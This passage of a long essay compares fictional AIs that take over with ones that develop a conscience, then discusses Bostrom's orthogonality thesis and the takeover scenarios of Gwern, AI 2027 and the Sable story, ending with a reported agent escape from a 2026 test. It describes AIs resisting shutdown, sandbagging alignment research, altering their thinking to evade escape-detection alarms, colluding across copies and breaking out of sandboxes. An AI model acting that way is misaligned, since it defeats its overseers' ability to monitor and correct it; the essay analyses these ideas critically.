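| The Entity | Sabotage a submarine | To survive, and apparently a nuclear war | Escapes into the networks and deceives people | Governments wanted to own it more than to destroy it | Hunt's team traps it in a small drive |
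| WOPR | Simulate wars and, later, launch the missiles | To win the game | NORAD gives it the launch officers' job | Switching it off would launch every missile | It works out that nobody can win |
| Skynet | Run America's defence | To destroy anyone who might threaten it | Congress pays for it and the military connects the weapons | It fired before its operators could shut it down | The human resistance, after decades of war |
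| VIKI | Run U.S. Robotics' systems under the Three Laws | To protect humanity by ruling it | The company links every new robot to it | It ranks preventing harm above obeying orders | Spooner destroys it, with help from Sonny and Calvin |
| Prime Intellect | Serve people under the Three Laws | That nobody should come to harm | Discovers how to change matter anywhere | No order can outrank its duty to prevent harm | Caroline and Lawrence argue with it |
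| Samaritan | Find threats for the government | To arrange human affairs as it thinks best | Greer talks officials into giving it their data | Officials believed that Greer would control it | A virus, then Reese, who dies making sure of the last copy |
| The Machine | Predict terrorist attacks | To save anyone in danger | The government gives it the country's cameras, calls and emails | Finch's limits gave it a reason to deceive him | The same virus, but a copy survives |

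### Power that people gave away

Six of the ten had most of their power before they disobeyed anyone. Governments put Colossus, WOPR and Skynet in charge of nuclear weapons and gave Samaritan and the Machine access to everybody's messages, while the company that used VIKI sold the robots that became its army. The people responsible usually had a respectable reason. Politicians panic and some missile officers won't turn their keys, so a machine that would do neither looks like an improvement. When one of these machines acts against its owners, it mostly has to refuse to give back the power it already has.

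P-1 is the clearest exception, since it broke into every computer it occupied. The Entity also got into the world's networks by itself, although the Americans had built it as a weapon and tested it on a submarine. Proteus relied on a terminal that the husband in the story had forgotten about. Better security might have stopped P-1, and a more careful husband would have stopped Proteus, but neither would have stopped Prime Intellect, which finds its power in the laws of physics. Once Lawrence had built it, no later decision could have kept that power from it.

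In several of these stories, a safeguard against one danger makes another one worse. The Americans fortify Colossus against Soviet sabotage and then can't get into it themselves. WOPR's missiles launch if the computer shuts down. This presumably prevents an enemy from winning by bombing NORAD, but it also prevents the generals from turning WOPR off. Finch seals the Machine to keep corrupt officials away from it, so nobody can correct it either. The designers thought hard about who might misuse the machine, but much less about what they would do if they changed their own minds.

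At most three of the ten takeover stories start with an attempted shutdown, even on a generous definition, although the genre has a reputation for starting that way. Skynet starts its war when people try to shut it down, at least in the T-800's account. Colossus fires its first missile when the two governments cut its link to Guardian, which isn't quite a shutdown but has the same effect on the plot. P-1 kills the investigator who has found it out. But Proteus locks the doors before anybody at ICON wants to shut it down, nobody has threatened VIKI when it orders its curfew, and Greer has Samaritan looking for Finch as soon as it gets the data. An attempted shutdown is still a useful turning point for a writer because it gives almost any machine a motive, since the machine has to stay switched on to achieve its goal, whether that is preventing war or having a child.

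Very few of these machines hate anyone. Colossus kills people to teach the others a lesson, VIKI thinks it is saving people, and Prime Intellect is devoted to them. In the Soviet film *Teens in the Universe* (1974), robots trying to make a planet's people happier have wiped them out by removing every trait that seemed to prevent happiness, including the urge to have children. AM, in Harlan Ellison's story, is the main exception. The Entity may be another, since the films never give it a good reason for wanting a war. GLaDOS, the computer in the *Portal* games, has a grudge against one woman, who destroyed it in the first game.

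People rarely destroy these machines. Six of the ten survive in some form when their stories end, counting the girl who speaks with Proteus's voice and the Entity in its drive. WOPR is also still running, and offers to play chess.

### Where a conscience comes from

Humans help most of the machines that pass the test for conscience, which is to defy orders or self-interest because they judge an act to be wrong. Finch teaches the Machine, and the T-800 learns about grief mainly from its time with John Connor. In two films from 2025, the machine also has a human companion and learns from her.

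In Joachim Rønning's *Tron: Ares*, Julian Dillinger's company turns computer programs into physical soldiers that fall apart after 29 minutes. Dillinger presents the best of them, Ares (Jared Leto), to his shareholders as perfect and expendable, and wants it to find a code that would make such bodies permanent. While raiding a rival company's network, Ares goes against its programming and tries to save an injured program, until Dillinger pulls Ares out. Ares then hunts down Eve Kim, the rival's chief executive, who destroys the drive containing the code. Dillinger can still get the code from Eve herself and doesn't mind if this kills her. Ares offers to free her if she will make its body permanent.

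The offer to Eve is a bargain, and shows only that Ares prefers living to dying. Ares's help for the injured program is better evidence, because Ares had nothing obvious to gain from it. Later, Kevin Flynn, the hero of the first *Tron*, gives Ares the permanence it wanted, and Ares immediately goes back to rescue Eve from Athena, Ares's former second-in-command. A machine that had only been bargaining would have left, so Ares passes the test. Athena also has a body and a moment of self-awareness, but it has orders to get the code "by any means" and kills Dillinger's mother when she tries to switch off the equipment.

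The heroine's conscience is harder to make believable in *M3GAN 2.0*, because M3GAN was a killer in the previous film. M3GAN, a robot doll, was the companion of a girl called Cady and attacked people who came between them. In Gerard Johnstone's sequel, it has survived as a backup in the smart home of its builder, Cady's aunt Gemma. It offers to help stop AMELIA, a military android that the Pentagon built from a copy of M3GAN's design, in return for a body. Gemma puts it in a harmless toy until it has proved itself. M3GAN apologizes to Cady, who asks it to help because that is the right thing to do, regardless of its programming. At the end, M3GAN tackles AMELIA, which is about to wipe out humanity, and Gemma sets off an electromagnetic pulse in M3GAN's arm that destroys both machines.

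This looks like the T-800's sacrifice, but M3GAN has left a copy of itself on Gemma's computer, so it loses little more than a body. The old M3GAN might well have done the same, since it was fiercely attached to Cady in the first film and Cady would die with everyone else if AMELIA won. The apology is weak evidence too, because a machine asking for a body has a reason to apologize whether or not it is sorry. M3GAN may have a conscience, but the film gives the audience no good way to tell.

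WOPR learned from practice that nuclear war is a bad game, and the judge in Timur Bekmambetov's *Mercy* (2026) also learns from practice. In Los Angeles in 2029, a special court straps people accused of violent crimes into a chair and gives them 90 minutes to prove their innocence to an artificial intelligence called Maddox (Rebecca Ferguson), or die. Chris Raven (Chris Pratt), a detective who has championed the court, is accused of murdering his wife. Maddox puts the probability of his guilt at 97.5 per cent, and he has to lower it to 92. Because an AI may not take a human life, a timer that Maddox doesn't control triggers the execution, and Maddox can only unlock the chair. Asimov described a similar loophole, in which a robot could drop a weight and then fail to catch it.

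Maddox helps Raven find the real murderer and lets him go. It also finds evidence that the first man the court executed had an alibi, which Raven's police partner had hidden to make the new system appear to work. Maddox admits that machines make mistakes, as people do. But weighing evidence is its job, and it loses nothing by the admission. A judge with a conscience might have refused to try anyone else in that chair, and Maddox does not. Clarisse Loughrey reasonably complained in *The Independent* that the film presents such horrors as "an agreeable norm".

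HAL 9000 reforms when somebody tells it the truth. *2001*, another essay on the University of Southern California site, calls HAL arguably the most influential homicidal AI in cinema. An early draft of the film had a gentler computer, Socrates. When its designer told it, as a demonstration, to cut off the oxygen to two hibernating men, it refused and cited Asimov's First Law. In the finished film, HAL cut off the hibernating crew's life support without anyone asking.

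In Arthur C. Clarke's sequel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), and in Peter Hyams's 1984 film of it, a Soviet and American crew travels to Jupiter, where HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, switches it back on. Chandra concludes that HAL broke down because it was ordered to keep a secret from the astronauts. In the film, he says that HAL was "told to lie by people who find it easy to lie", a line that the essay *2001* quotes. In the novel, an official named Heywood Floyd is to blame for the order, whereas in the film the White House is to blame and Floyd denies all knowledge of it, though his signature is on the order.

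The crew then has to leave Jupiter in a hurry, and can only do so by using HAL's ship, the *Discovery*, as a booster rocket and abandoning it to be destroyed. In the film, they keep this from HAL despite what they have just learned about its breakdown. During the countdown, HAL notices that something extraordinary is happening to the planet and recommends staying to study it. Chandra finally explains that everyone will die if they stay and that HAL may be destroyed if they go. HAL replies, "Thank you for telling me the truth" (quoted in Filmsite's *Greatest Film Scenes*), and carries on with the escape. In the novel, the crew is honest with HAL from the start.

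HAL narrowly passes this test. It gives up its existence and the chance to study the strangest thing anyone has seen, though nobody could have forced it to fire the engines. It is less clear whether HAL judges anything to be wrong, since it doesn't say so and doesn't mention the men it killed when it says goodbye. According to Chandra's diagnosis, HAL was not to blame at all, so perhaps it is only a well-made machine that works properly again. Even so, HAL would have stayed if it cared only about the mission.

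Chandra tells HAL that people will die, but this can persuade HAL only if it already cares about them. Kirk's argument with M-5 also relies on a belief that the machine already holds.

In *Portal* (2007), a puzzle game from the American studio Valve, a computer called GLaDOS runs the test centre of a company called Aperture Science. After it attacks the staff with a neurotoxin, the survivors attach a "morality core" to give it a conscience. According to Combine OverWiki, a fan-written encyclopedia of the games, GLaDOS then announces that it has "lost all interest in killing" and only wants to do science. It proposes an experiment with cats and boxes for the company's "Bring Your Cat to Work Day", and says it needs a little neurotoxin for this. The scientists agree, and GLaDOS uses the neurotoxin to force them to be its test subjects.

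The player controls one such subject, a woman called Chell. For most of the game, GLaDOS is a voice that encourages her and promises her cake, and then it tries to lower her into a fire. In the final scene, Chell knocks off the morality core and burns it, and GLaDOS's voice changes as it starts filling the room with neurotoxin. *Analyzing the antagonist; how Portal's GLaDoS echoes patriarchal values*, a post on a Finnish university blog, describes the new voice as deeper and more seductive, and reports the argument that the game treats female sexuality as something to keep under control. That would explain why GLaDOS sounds flirtatious after losing its morality core, even though flirtation is unrelated to murder.

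The core restrains GLaDOS without giving it a conscience. It stopped GLaDOS from killing the staff outright but left it free to put them through deadly tests, as one might expect of a device that blocks a particular kind of act. GLaDOS never comes to agree with the restriction. In *Portal 2* (2011), GLaDOS discovers that its makers based its mind on a woman called Caroline. It feels relief that Chell has survived, traces the feeling to Caroline, and deletes her. It still lets Chell go, but for the practical reason that killing her has proved too hard. Lanning did better in *I, Robot* with Sonny, whose extra system lets it judge for itself.

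The common impression that takeover plots are far more frequent than conscience plots is probably right, but it rests on famous examples. Nobody seems to have published a count of films that would test it, and counting would be difficult because two people could classify *M3GAN 2.0* differently. The stories discussed here can't show how common each plot is, because most were chosen for having one or the other.

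The latest films about machines that develop a conscience are unlikely to have encouraged the studios. *M3GAN* took about $182 million, but the sequel, in which the doll reforms, took $39 million. Its producer, Jason Blum, said afterwards that the filmmakers had thought they could do anything with the character, including turning it from a villain into a heroine. *Tron: Ares* took $142 million after costing at least $180 million to make. Mixed reviews may explain these results as much as the plots do, and *Terminator 2*, which also features a reformed killer, was an enormous hit.

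### Would a clever enough machine see what is right?

Nobody at ICON taught Proteus to care about sea creatures. It seems to have reached its view of the mining by thinking about it, and many of these plots assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind will form moral views this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against that assumption in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

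Suppose, for example, that a programmer changes how a chess program scores positions, so that it now aims to lose. It will search just as far ahead as before and lose skillfully, because the search doesn't determine which result the program aims for. Bostrom's own examples are stranger, and include a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. David Hume had already argued in the eighteenth century that reason can show us how to get what we want but can't make us want it.

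The thesis is a claim about what is possible, not a prediction that clever machines will be wicked or that their builders will give them bad goals. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for a simple system to hold. The thesis implies only that we can't rely on intelligence alone to make a machine good.

A moral realist, who believes that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, can reply with an argument in four steps:

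1. There are truths about right and wrong.
2. A mind that could discover the hardest truths of mathematics and physics would discover these as well.
3. Anyone who fully understands that an act is wrong has a motive not to do it, strong enough to prevail in a rational mind.
4. A sufficiently intelligent machine would therefore behave well, whatever its builders had told it to want.

Realists disagree about the third step. Some think a person can know that an act is wrong and not care, in which case a machine might learn all of ethics and ignore it. Others say that a goal can be irrational in itself. Derek Parfit imagined a man who dislikes pain as much as anyone but doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on the Wednesday. He isn't wrong about the facts or about how to get what he wants, but he is clearly irrational. Perhaps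 wanting nothing but paperclips is irrational in the same way, and a fully rational mind would lose that goal.

Bostrom can defend the thesis without refuting Parfit. He allows that there may be moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, but replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still be unable to grasp them. This seems right, and a takeover requires only the planning, since Skynet can out-plan the generals without being wise. The realist can fairly say that such a mind is missing something, but it could still harm people.

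The realist also has to consider what the machine might discover. VIKI and Samaritan both believe they understand more than people do, and both claim that people need a ruler. If a machine were much cleverer than us, we would find it hard to tell its moral discoveries from its mistakes. Someone who trusts intelligence to find the moral truth would have to take VIKI's verdict more seriously than the film does.

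Most takeover stories fit Bostrom's thesis, and many predate it. Colossus surpasses human mathematics within days and goes on preventing war. In Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* (2011), a hedge fund's trading program spreads from server to server with no purpose except to survive by making money. *Person of Interest* comes closest to a controlled comparison, since the Machine and Samaritan have similar powers but very different makers, and end up with opposite views of how to treat people. *Portal* turns the thesis into a joke. GLaDOS has separate attachments for morality, curiosity, anger and intelligence, so Chell can remove the first without touching the others. Aperture had even given GLaDOS a core called Wheatley to supply it with bad ideas, apparently because making it stupider would make it less dangerous.

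Fewer films support the realist. *Tron: Ares* supports the realist best, because Ares tries to save the injured program before any human has shown Ares sympathy. *Demon Seed* gives weaker support, since Proteus sees that mining the sea is wrong but not that raping Susan is, which ought to be easier to see. In *WarGames*, WOPR becomes peaceful by thinking harder, but it has only discovered a fact about winning, which a heartless player could also use. In *M3GAN 2.0*, AMELIA becomes self-aware and plans to kill everybody, although it shares a design with M3GAN, which has just apologized. If self-awareness showed a machine what was right, AMELIA should have seen it too.

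### A face or a friend

In these stories, the systems that take over usually have no single location, while the machines that develop a conscience are often ones a person can sit next to. This is partly because a single robot can be in only one place and can't easily seize a country, whereas a system that controls every missile doesn't need a body. Robots with bodies can take over if there are enough of them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a crowd of robots slaughters most of humanity, and two individual robots then acquire love and compassion.

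A body also makes a machine's sacrifice believable, because the audience can see what the machine stands to lose. The T-800 has only one chip, which is destroyed in molten steel. A program that can copy itself gives up very little, which spoils M3GAN's farewell. *Person of Interest* seems designed to avoid this problem. It confines the Machine to a briefcase and gives it a dead friend's voice before the audience is meant to mourn it.

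The more interesting reason is that a machine with a friend deals with people one at a time. Colossus and Samaritan handle whole populations, so a death looks to them like a small change in a large total. VIKI can kill a human being for the sake of humanity, but the T-800 would have trouble doing so with John beside it. A machine that watches everybody can still have a conscience, as the Machine does, though it may have helped that Finch used a chess lesson to teach it that people are not pieces to be sacrificed.

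Having a friend matters more to a machine's conscience than having a face. Athena, AMELIA and the T-1000 all have faces but no conscience, and nobody tries to befriend them until it is far too late. The Machine and M-5 have no faces, and HAL has only a lens, but each has a devoted maker. HAL's maker, Chandra, would gladly stay behind with it on the *Discovery*. Even a devoted friend isn't always enough, as P-1's behavior after Burgess's death shows, because a conscience also has to extend to people the machine has never met.

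Films that give a conscience to a pleasant machine also encourage viewers to judge machines by their manners, a habit that the shape-shifting T-1000 exploits.

Writers also tend to get rid of good machines. M-5 switches itself off, the T-800 is lowered into molten steel, and HAL burns up with its ship. Mike, the computer that wins the Moon's independence in Heinlein's novel, ends the war in control of nearly everything the colonists need to stay alive. Near the end of the book, an explosion destroys its personality and leaves an ordinary machine that obeys orders, so the colonists never have to decide whether they want a friend with that much power over them.

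## What AI researchers object to, and the takeover stories they wrote

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that films about machines that become conscious and hate people have taught audiences to worry about the wrong thing. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he says that what matters is "competence, not consciousness". A machine can be dangerous if it has a goal slightly different from ours and the skill to achieve it. One of his examples is a robot that has no fear of death but resists being switched off because it then couldn't fetch the coffee. Russell doesn't object to fiction itself, and he helped make *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film in which swarms of tiny armed drones, none of them conscious, kill people chosen by somebody else.

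The economist Jakub Growiec opens his takeover story, *Agent 002* (2025), by complaining that people can't imagine a mind without making it human, as they did with the Greek gods, who behaved like Greeks, and the Lion King, who was a lion in name only.

In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom objected to how these stories end. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nobody to replace it. He thought this ending wouldn't be much fun to watch, but might be much more probable than a human victory over robot warriors.

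Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, quotes Bostrom with approval and goes further. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that allowing for happy endings isn't enough, because a novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can list several and say how likely each one is. To show why a story can't be written like a forecast, he describes a hero who creeps through an alien spaceship carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

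Each detail a novelist adds makes the story less likely. A plot of twenty steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of following from the one before, has only about a 12 per cent chance of happening.

Yudkowsky objects even more to using a film to pick the question. If the future could go a million ways, all equally likely at first, singling one out takes about 20 bits of evidence, because each bit halves the possibilities and a million halved twenty times leaves about one. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped gathering nearly all of that evidence and is arguing about the last step.

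Yudkowsky says people cite *The Terminator* as if it were a historical event, though he doesn't claim that they believe what they see. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date Skynet becomes self-aware in the film. But when people hear about a plan to build a very clever machine, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky once caught himself indignantly explaining that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel was weak only because he had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

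### In defence of the stories

Russell's objection does not apply to machines such as Colossus and VIKI, which cause trouble in the way he describes, by pursuing a goal too well. Bostrom's objection applies more to Hollywood films than to printed fiction. In print, Williamson's Underhill ends up with his hands folded, and Forster's people die with their Machine. Hollywood has exceptions too, since Colossus also wins in the film.

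Yudkowsky's objection is harder to answer, because an invented case can't show how often anything happens. But it can refute a general claim. Someone who says that a machine built to guard people from harm must be safe has to explain what would stop it from behaving like Williamson's humanoids, even though no humanoids have ever existed. Philosophers often use invented cases this way, including Bostrom's paperclip machine. Because an author can make anything happen, readers have to check for themselves that each step follows.

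Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, agrees with the researchers that nobody should take these machines literally. In *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* (2021), she says the real dangers come from governments and companies using AI to score, nudge and watch people. In her view, fictional AI is a dramatic device and a metaphor for human and political problems, not a forecast. Read this way, *Demon Seed* is about a man who runs his wife's house, and it hardly matters whether Proteus could work. But this defence abandons the claim that the stories warn people about computers, and James Cameron, for one, thinks his did.

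In a 2019 paper, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and found that the hopes in them are paired with fears. People hope that machines will do all the work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope for power over their enemies but fear an uprising by the machines. Cave and Dihal argue that hope turns into fear when people stop believing they are in control. A story can therefore help people decide where they would want control back before anyone has built the machine. Reagan used a film sensibly when he asked General Vessey whether *WarGames* could really happen, instead of treating it as proof that it would.

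### What the public thinks

The researchers' complaint matters more if films change what people believe, and the evidence for that is thin. Writers on the subject usually cite *"Scary Robots"* (2019), a survey in which Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan asked a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in the UK how they felt about eight common ideas about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. They also asked what AI was and whether the respondents could influence it.

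Only two of the eight ideas, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, produced more excitement than concern. Most of the others made people anxious, including some that the researchers had classed as hopes. When asked to define AI, 42 per cent gave a plausible answer and 25 per cent said it meant robots. People generally felt they had no control over how AI developed, and blamed companies, governments or technological progress.

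Hollywood films seem a likely source of the robots, but newspapers also illustrate articles about software with pictures of robots, and a single survey can't separate the two influences. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came a little closer in a 2018 study, which found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people who already distrust military robots may choose to watch such films. A better test would question viewers before and after a film and compare them with people who had watched something else.

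### Clippy

Three takeover stories by people who work on AI or write about its risks try to avoid the faults that Russell, Bostrom and Yudkowsky complain of. Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) uses only known kinds of machine learning. A tired researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an experiment because a reviewer has demanded error bars, then goes out drinking. His program, HQU, trains on an enormous range of tasks and receives a reward, a number that goes up when it does well. The run is just small enough that he doesn't have to report it under an international safety agreement.

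Overnight, and partly by luck, HQU develops an idea of itself as something that exists in a world, and works out that its reward is just another piece of software. Then it comes across an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, which behaves well until it is strong enough to turn on its makers. Clippy's situation looks a lot like its own. HQU puts the chance that it is Clippy at one in 100,000. But Clippy could seize the computers, set its own reward as high as it liked and make sure that nobody ever lowered it. If that reward is more than 100,000 times as large as the reward for ordinary good work, acting like Clippy has the higher expected reward, even at those odds. So HQU starts to do what Clippy would do, then takes its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy.

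HQU, the villain of this carefully researched takeover story, justifies all this to itself by noting that fiction often predicts the real world. It is generalising from fictional evidence, the error Yudkowsky's essay had described fifteen years earlier.

HQU escapes through the web access that its training requires. It assumes people are already hunting for it, so it moves fast, although nobody has noticed and the researcher is asleep. Within days it has stolen a fortune, taken over a billion devices and started so many quarrels online that the people who might have understood what was happening are busy defending their reputations. A government laboratory has its own AI, which is very slow because its builders made it very safe. That AI finally tells the managers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". They lack the authority to do so and run the analysis again, and Clippy's drones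 destroy the laboratory. Clippy builds a stronger successor, which kills humanity with microscopic machines. Since it can't be certain that the universe is empty, it launches the world's remaining missiles and sets off for the stars.

In the story, HQU knows that people would call its plan cheating but "just doesn't care". Its reward doesn't fall when somebody dies, so it has nothing to base a conscience on. Near the end, Gwern assures the reader that the machine isn't conscious and only fake-plans and fake-learns, then adds in brackets that the deaths are real. He is making Russell's point again, as a joke at the expense of anyone comforted by the machine's lack of consciousness.

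The weak spot in Gwern's story is its reliance on luck. Its world is full of bigger AI systems, so he has to say that a small experiment happened to produce something that none of them had.

### Two endings for 2027

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a company builds the dangerous machine on purpose and in stages, so the plot doesn't depend on a lucky accident. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the team's text to make it readable. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They describe the result as an attempt at accurate prediction.

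An American company, OpenBrain, trains AI systems to do AI research, so that each one helps to build the next, while a Chinese rival is a couple of months behind. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a person. The company has written down the principles it wants Agent-4 to hold, but the training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few areas it rewards answers that look honest whether or not they are. Agent-4 ends up caring about human preferences roughly as much as people care about those of insects, and it wants to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown.

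OpenBrain relies on Agent-4 for research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. Agent-4 plans to use the research to build a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain catches it when copies of Agent-4 get better at some of the alignment work after someone adds random noise to them, which suggests that Agent-4 had been doing the work badly on purpose. An employee leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

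In one ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick changes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins power by being the most useful adviser politicians have ever had. It persuades the American military to hand over more and more control, while the Chinese AI does the same in Beijing. The two machines then negotiate a peace treaty, to great public relief, and design a joint successor that is secretly loyal to neither country. For a while there are cures for most diseases and nobody is poor. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories, the successor releases engineered diseases that kill nearly everyone, and drones kill the survivors. It later breeds humanlike creatures that sit in offices all day, excitedly approving of everything.

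In the other ending, the vote is 6–4 for slowing down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that links the copies of Agent-4, questions older copies separately and catches them in contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which still has bad goals but has to think in English, so people can read its thoughts. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, but the researchers can see how its goals went wrong and train Safer-2 to have better ones. By the spring of 2028 they have an obedient superintelligence, a machine far better than the best people at every kind of thinking. Ten to twenty executives and officials control it, and the story leaves open whether they will ever give up that power.

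In this ending, two committee members vote differently and humanity survives. The later Safer machines have good values, but they don't have a conscience in the sense used for M-5, because they never defy an order or give anything up on moral grounds. The characters who act on conscience are people, such as the employee who leaks the memo and any committee members who refuse to help the others seize power. *AI 2027* describes the outcome as muddling through with some luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", and stresses that it is not a recommendation.

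Critics attacked the scenario from opposite sides. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the research but calls the race ending the only realistic one, because the other depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the plague. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the story gives the attacker powers far beyond today's but leaves everybody else with today's defences, even though they too would have had years of advanced AI. That is a strong objection to a plague in 2027. By 2030 in the story, though, the same machine runs the armies and most of the economy on both sides of the Pacific, so it isn't clear whose AI would defend people.

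*AI 2027* gives dates, so readers can see where its predictions are wrong. Its writers added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as people in every area, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the team, accepts the point about burdensome detail. He says a vague story is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something to examine. Early in 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, two years of events in the scenario would take about three.

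According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. The same team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which America and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Thomas Larsen, another of the writers, was arguing for such a slowdown in July 2026. He told Axios that the world is heading for a "really scary status quo" (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

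### Sable

Yudkowsky eventually wrote a takeover story himself, which fills the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. SuperSummary's study guide to the book summarizes the story chapter by chapter.

A company called Galvanic gives its new model, Sable, one night on 200,000 chips to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate that a person would need at least 14,000 years to think as many thoughts. Galvanic has fitted alarms that go off when a model starts thinking about escape. After an hour, Sable has changed the way it thinks so much that the alarms no longer detect the signs.

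Training gave Sable a drive to learn and to use resources efficiently, and it sees that it could do more of both if it were free. It can't get out that night, but it knows that in the morning Galvanic will strengthen whatever habits of thought produced the answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants future copies to have while it does the mathematics. It solves several problems but leaves the most famous one, the Riemann Hypothesis, unsolved, because a proof would attract attention.

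Galvanic is delighted and sells Sable to other companies. The copies find one another, steal a complete Sable and run it where nobody is watching. It earns money, befriends lonely people and sabotages rival laboratories. It still needs humans to keep the electricity on, so it looks for a disease that would let it choose whom to save. The virus it designs gives people up to twelve kinds of cancer. Only Sable can work out each patient's treatment quickly enough. Soon every suitable chip in the world is running it, and shutting it down would mean abandoning the sick. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots fill the empty jobs.

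Sable can't simply make itself smarter, because more training might produce a machine that wants something else. Galvanic has the same problem. Agent-4 shares this worry, and in both stories the machine takes alignment more seriously than its makers did. Three years after leaving the lab, Sable understands its own mind well enough to rewrite it safely, and becomes superintelligent. It boils the oceans to cool its reactors. The book suggests that Sable would probably kill the remaining people on purpose, though it might not need to.

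According to the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Sable's thinking illustrates how AI tends to acquire "weird and unintended preferences". A conscience would be one of countless preferences Sable could have picked up, and nothing in its training favoured it. M-5 was different because its maker had copied his own mind into it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also made concessions to the reader. They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. If Galvanic had simply told Sable to improve itself, the plot could have gone almost straight to the last chapter. In 2007 Yudkowsky had complained that storytelling and forecasting have different requirements, and here he met those of storytelling. He and Soares acknowledge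 this in a coda, where they say that only the ending is a prediction. They compare the situation to playing Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, because you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves.

The comparison assumes that a superintelligence would be playing against us, as Stockfish is designed to do with its opponent. The critics dispute this, and it remains an open question. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their reply to the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is a fair description of the Sable story at least. If the company, the virus and the dates are all optional, only humanity's survival could count against the story. Kokotajlo's team took a greater risk of being proved wrong.

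In a critique in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like a machine's motives have to be for it to be safe. Those motives may not need to include a conscience, since the old robots in *I, Robot* protected Spooner without one. The AI in Context video team questions how much new technology the plot needs. In their version, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, much as current systems do, and they think the danger might be just as real.

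In all three stories, people could have stopped. The researcher at MoogleBook ignores the purpose of the reporting rule, and the committee at OpenBrain has the memo in front of it. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, places the point of no return at the moment when Galvanic carries on despite the warning signs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

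Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their ability to attack computer systems and carried out the break-in nicknamed "Skynet Day". METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

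METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Among the machines in these stories, they most resemble HQU, which also breaks out of its training because of a score. As Russell would have expected, they did real damage without any sign of hatred. They didn't try to rule anyone, and people regained control, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts to get the better of Agent-4 by cutting the link between its copies, whereas OpenAI had thought that its agents had no such link.

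About 500 of the agents did not join the attack. That is not evidence that they thought it was wrong, since they might have been busy with something else.

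## What happens when AI systems are trained on these stories

HQU, the program in Gwern's story, turns on its makers after it reads about an evil AI and works out that it might be that AI. Some researchers suspect that real systems are learning bad behavior in a simpler way. The programs behind today's AI assistants first learn to continue text, and that text includes many stories about computers that won't let anyone switch them off.

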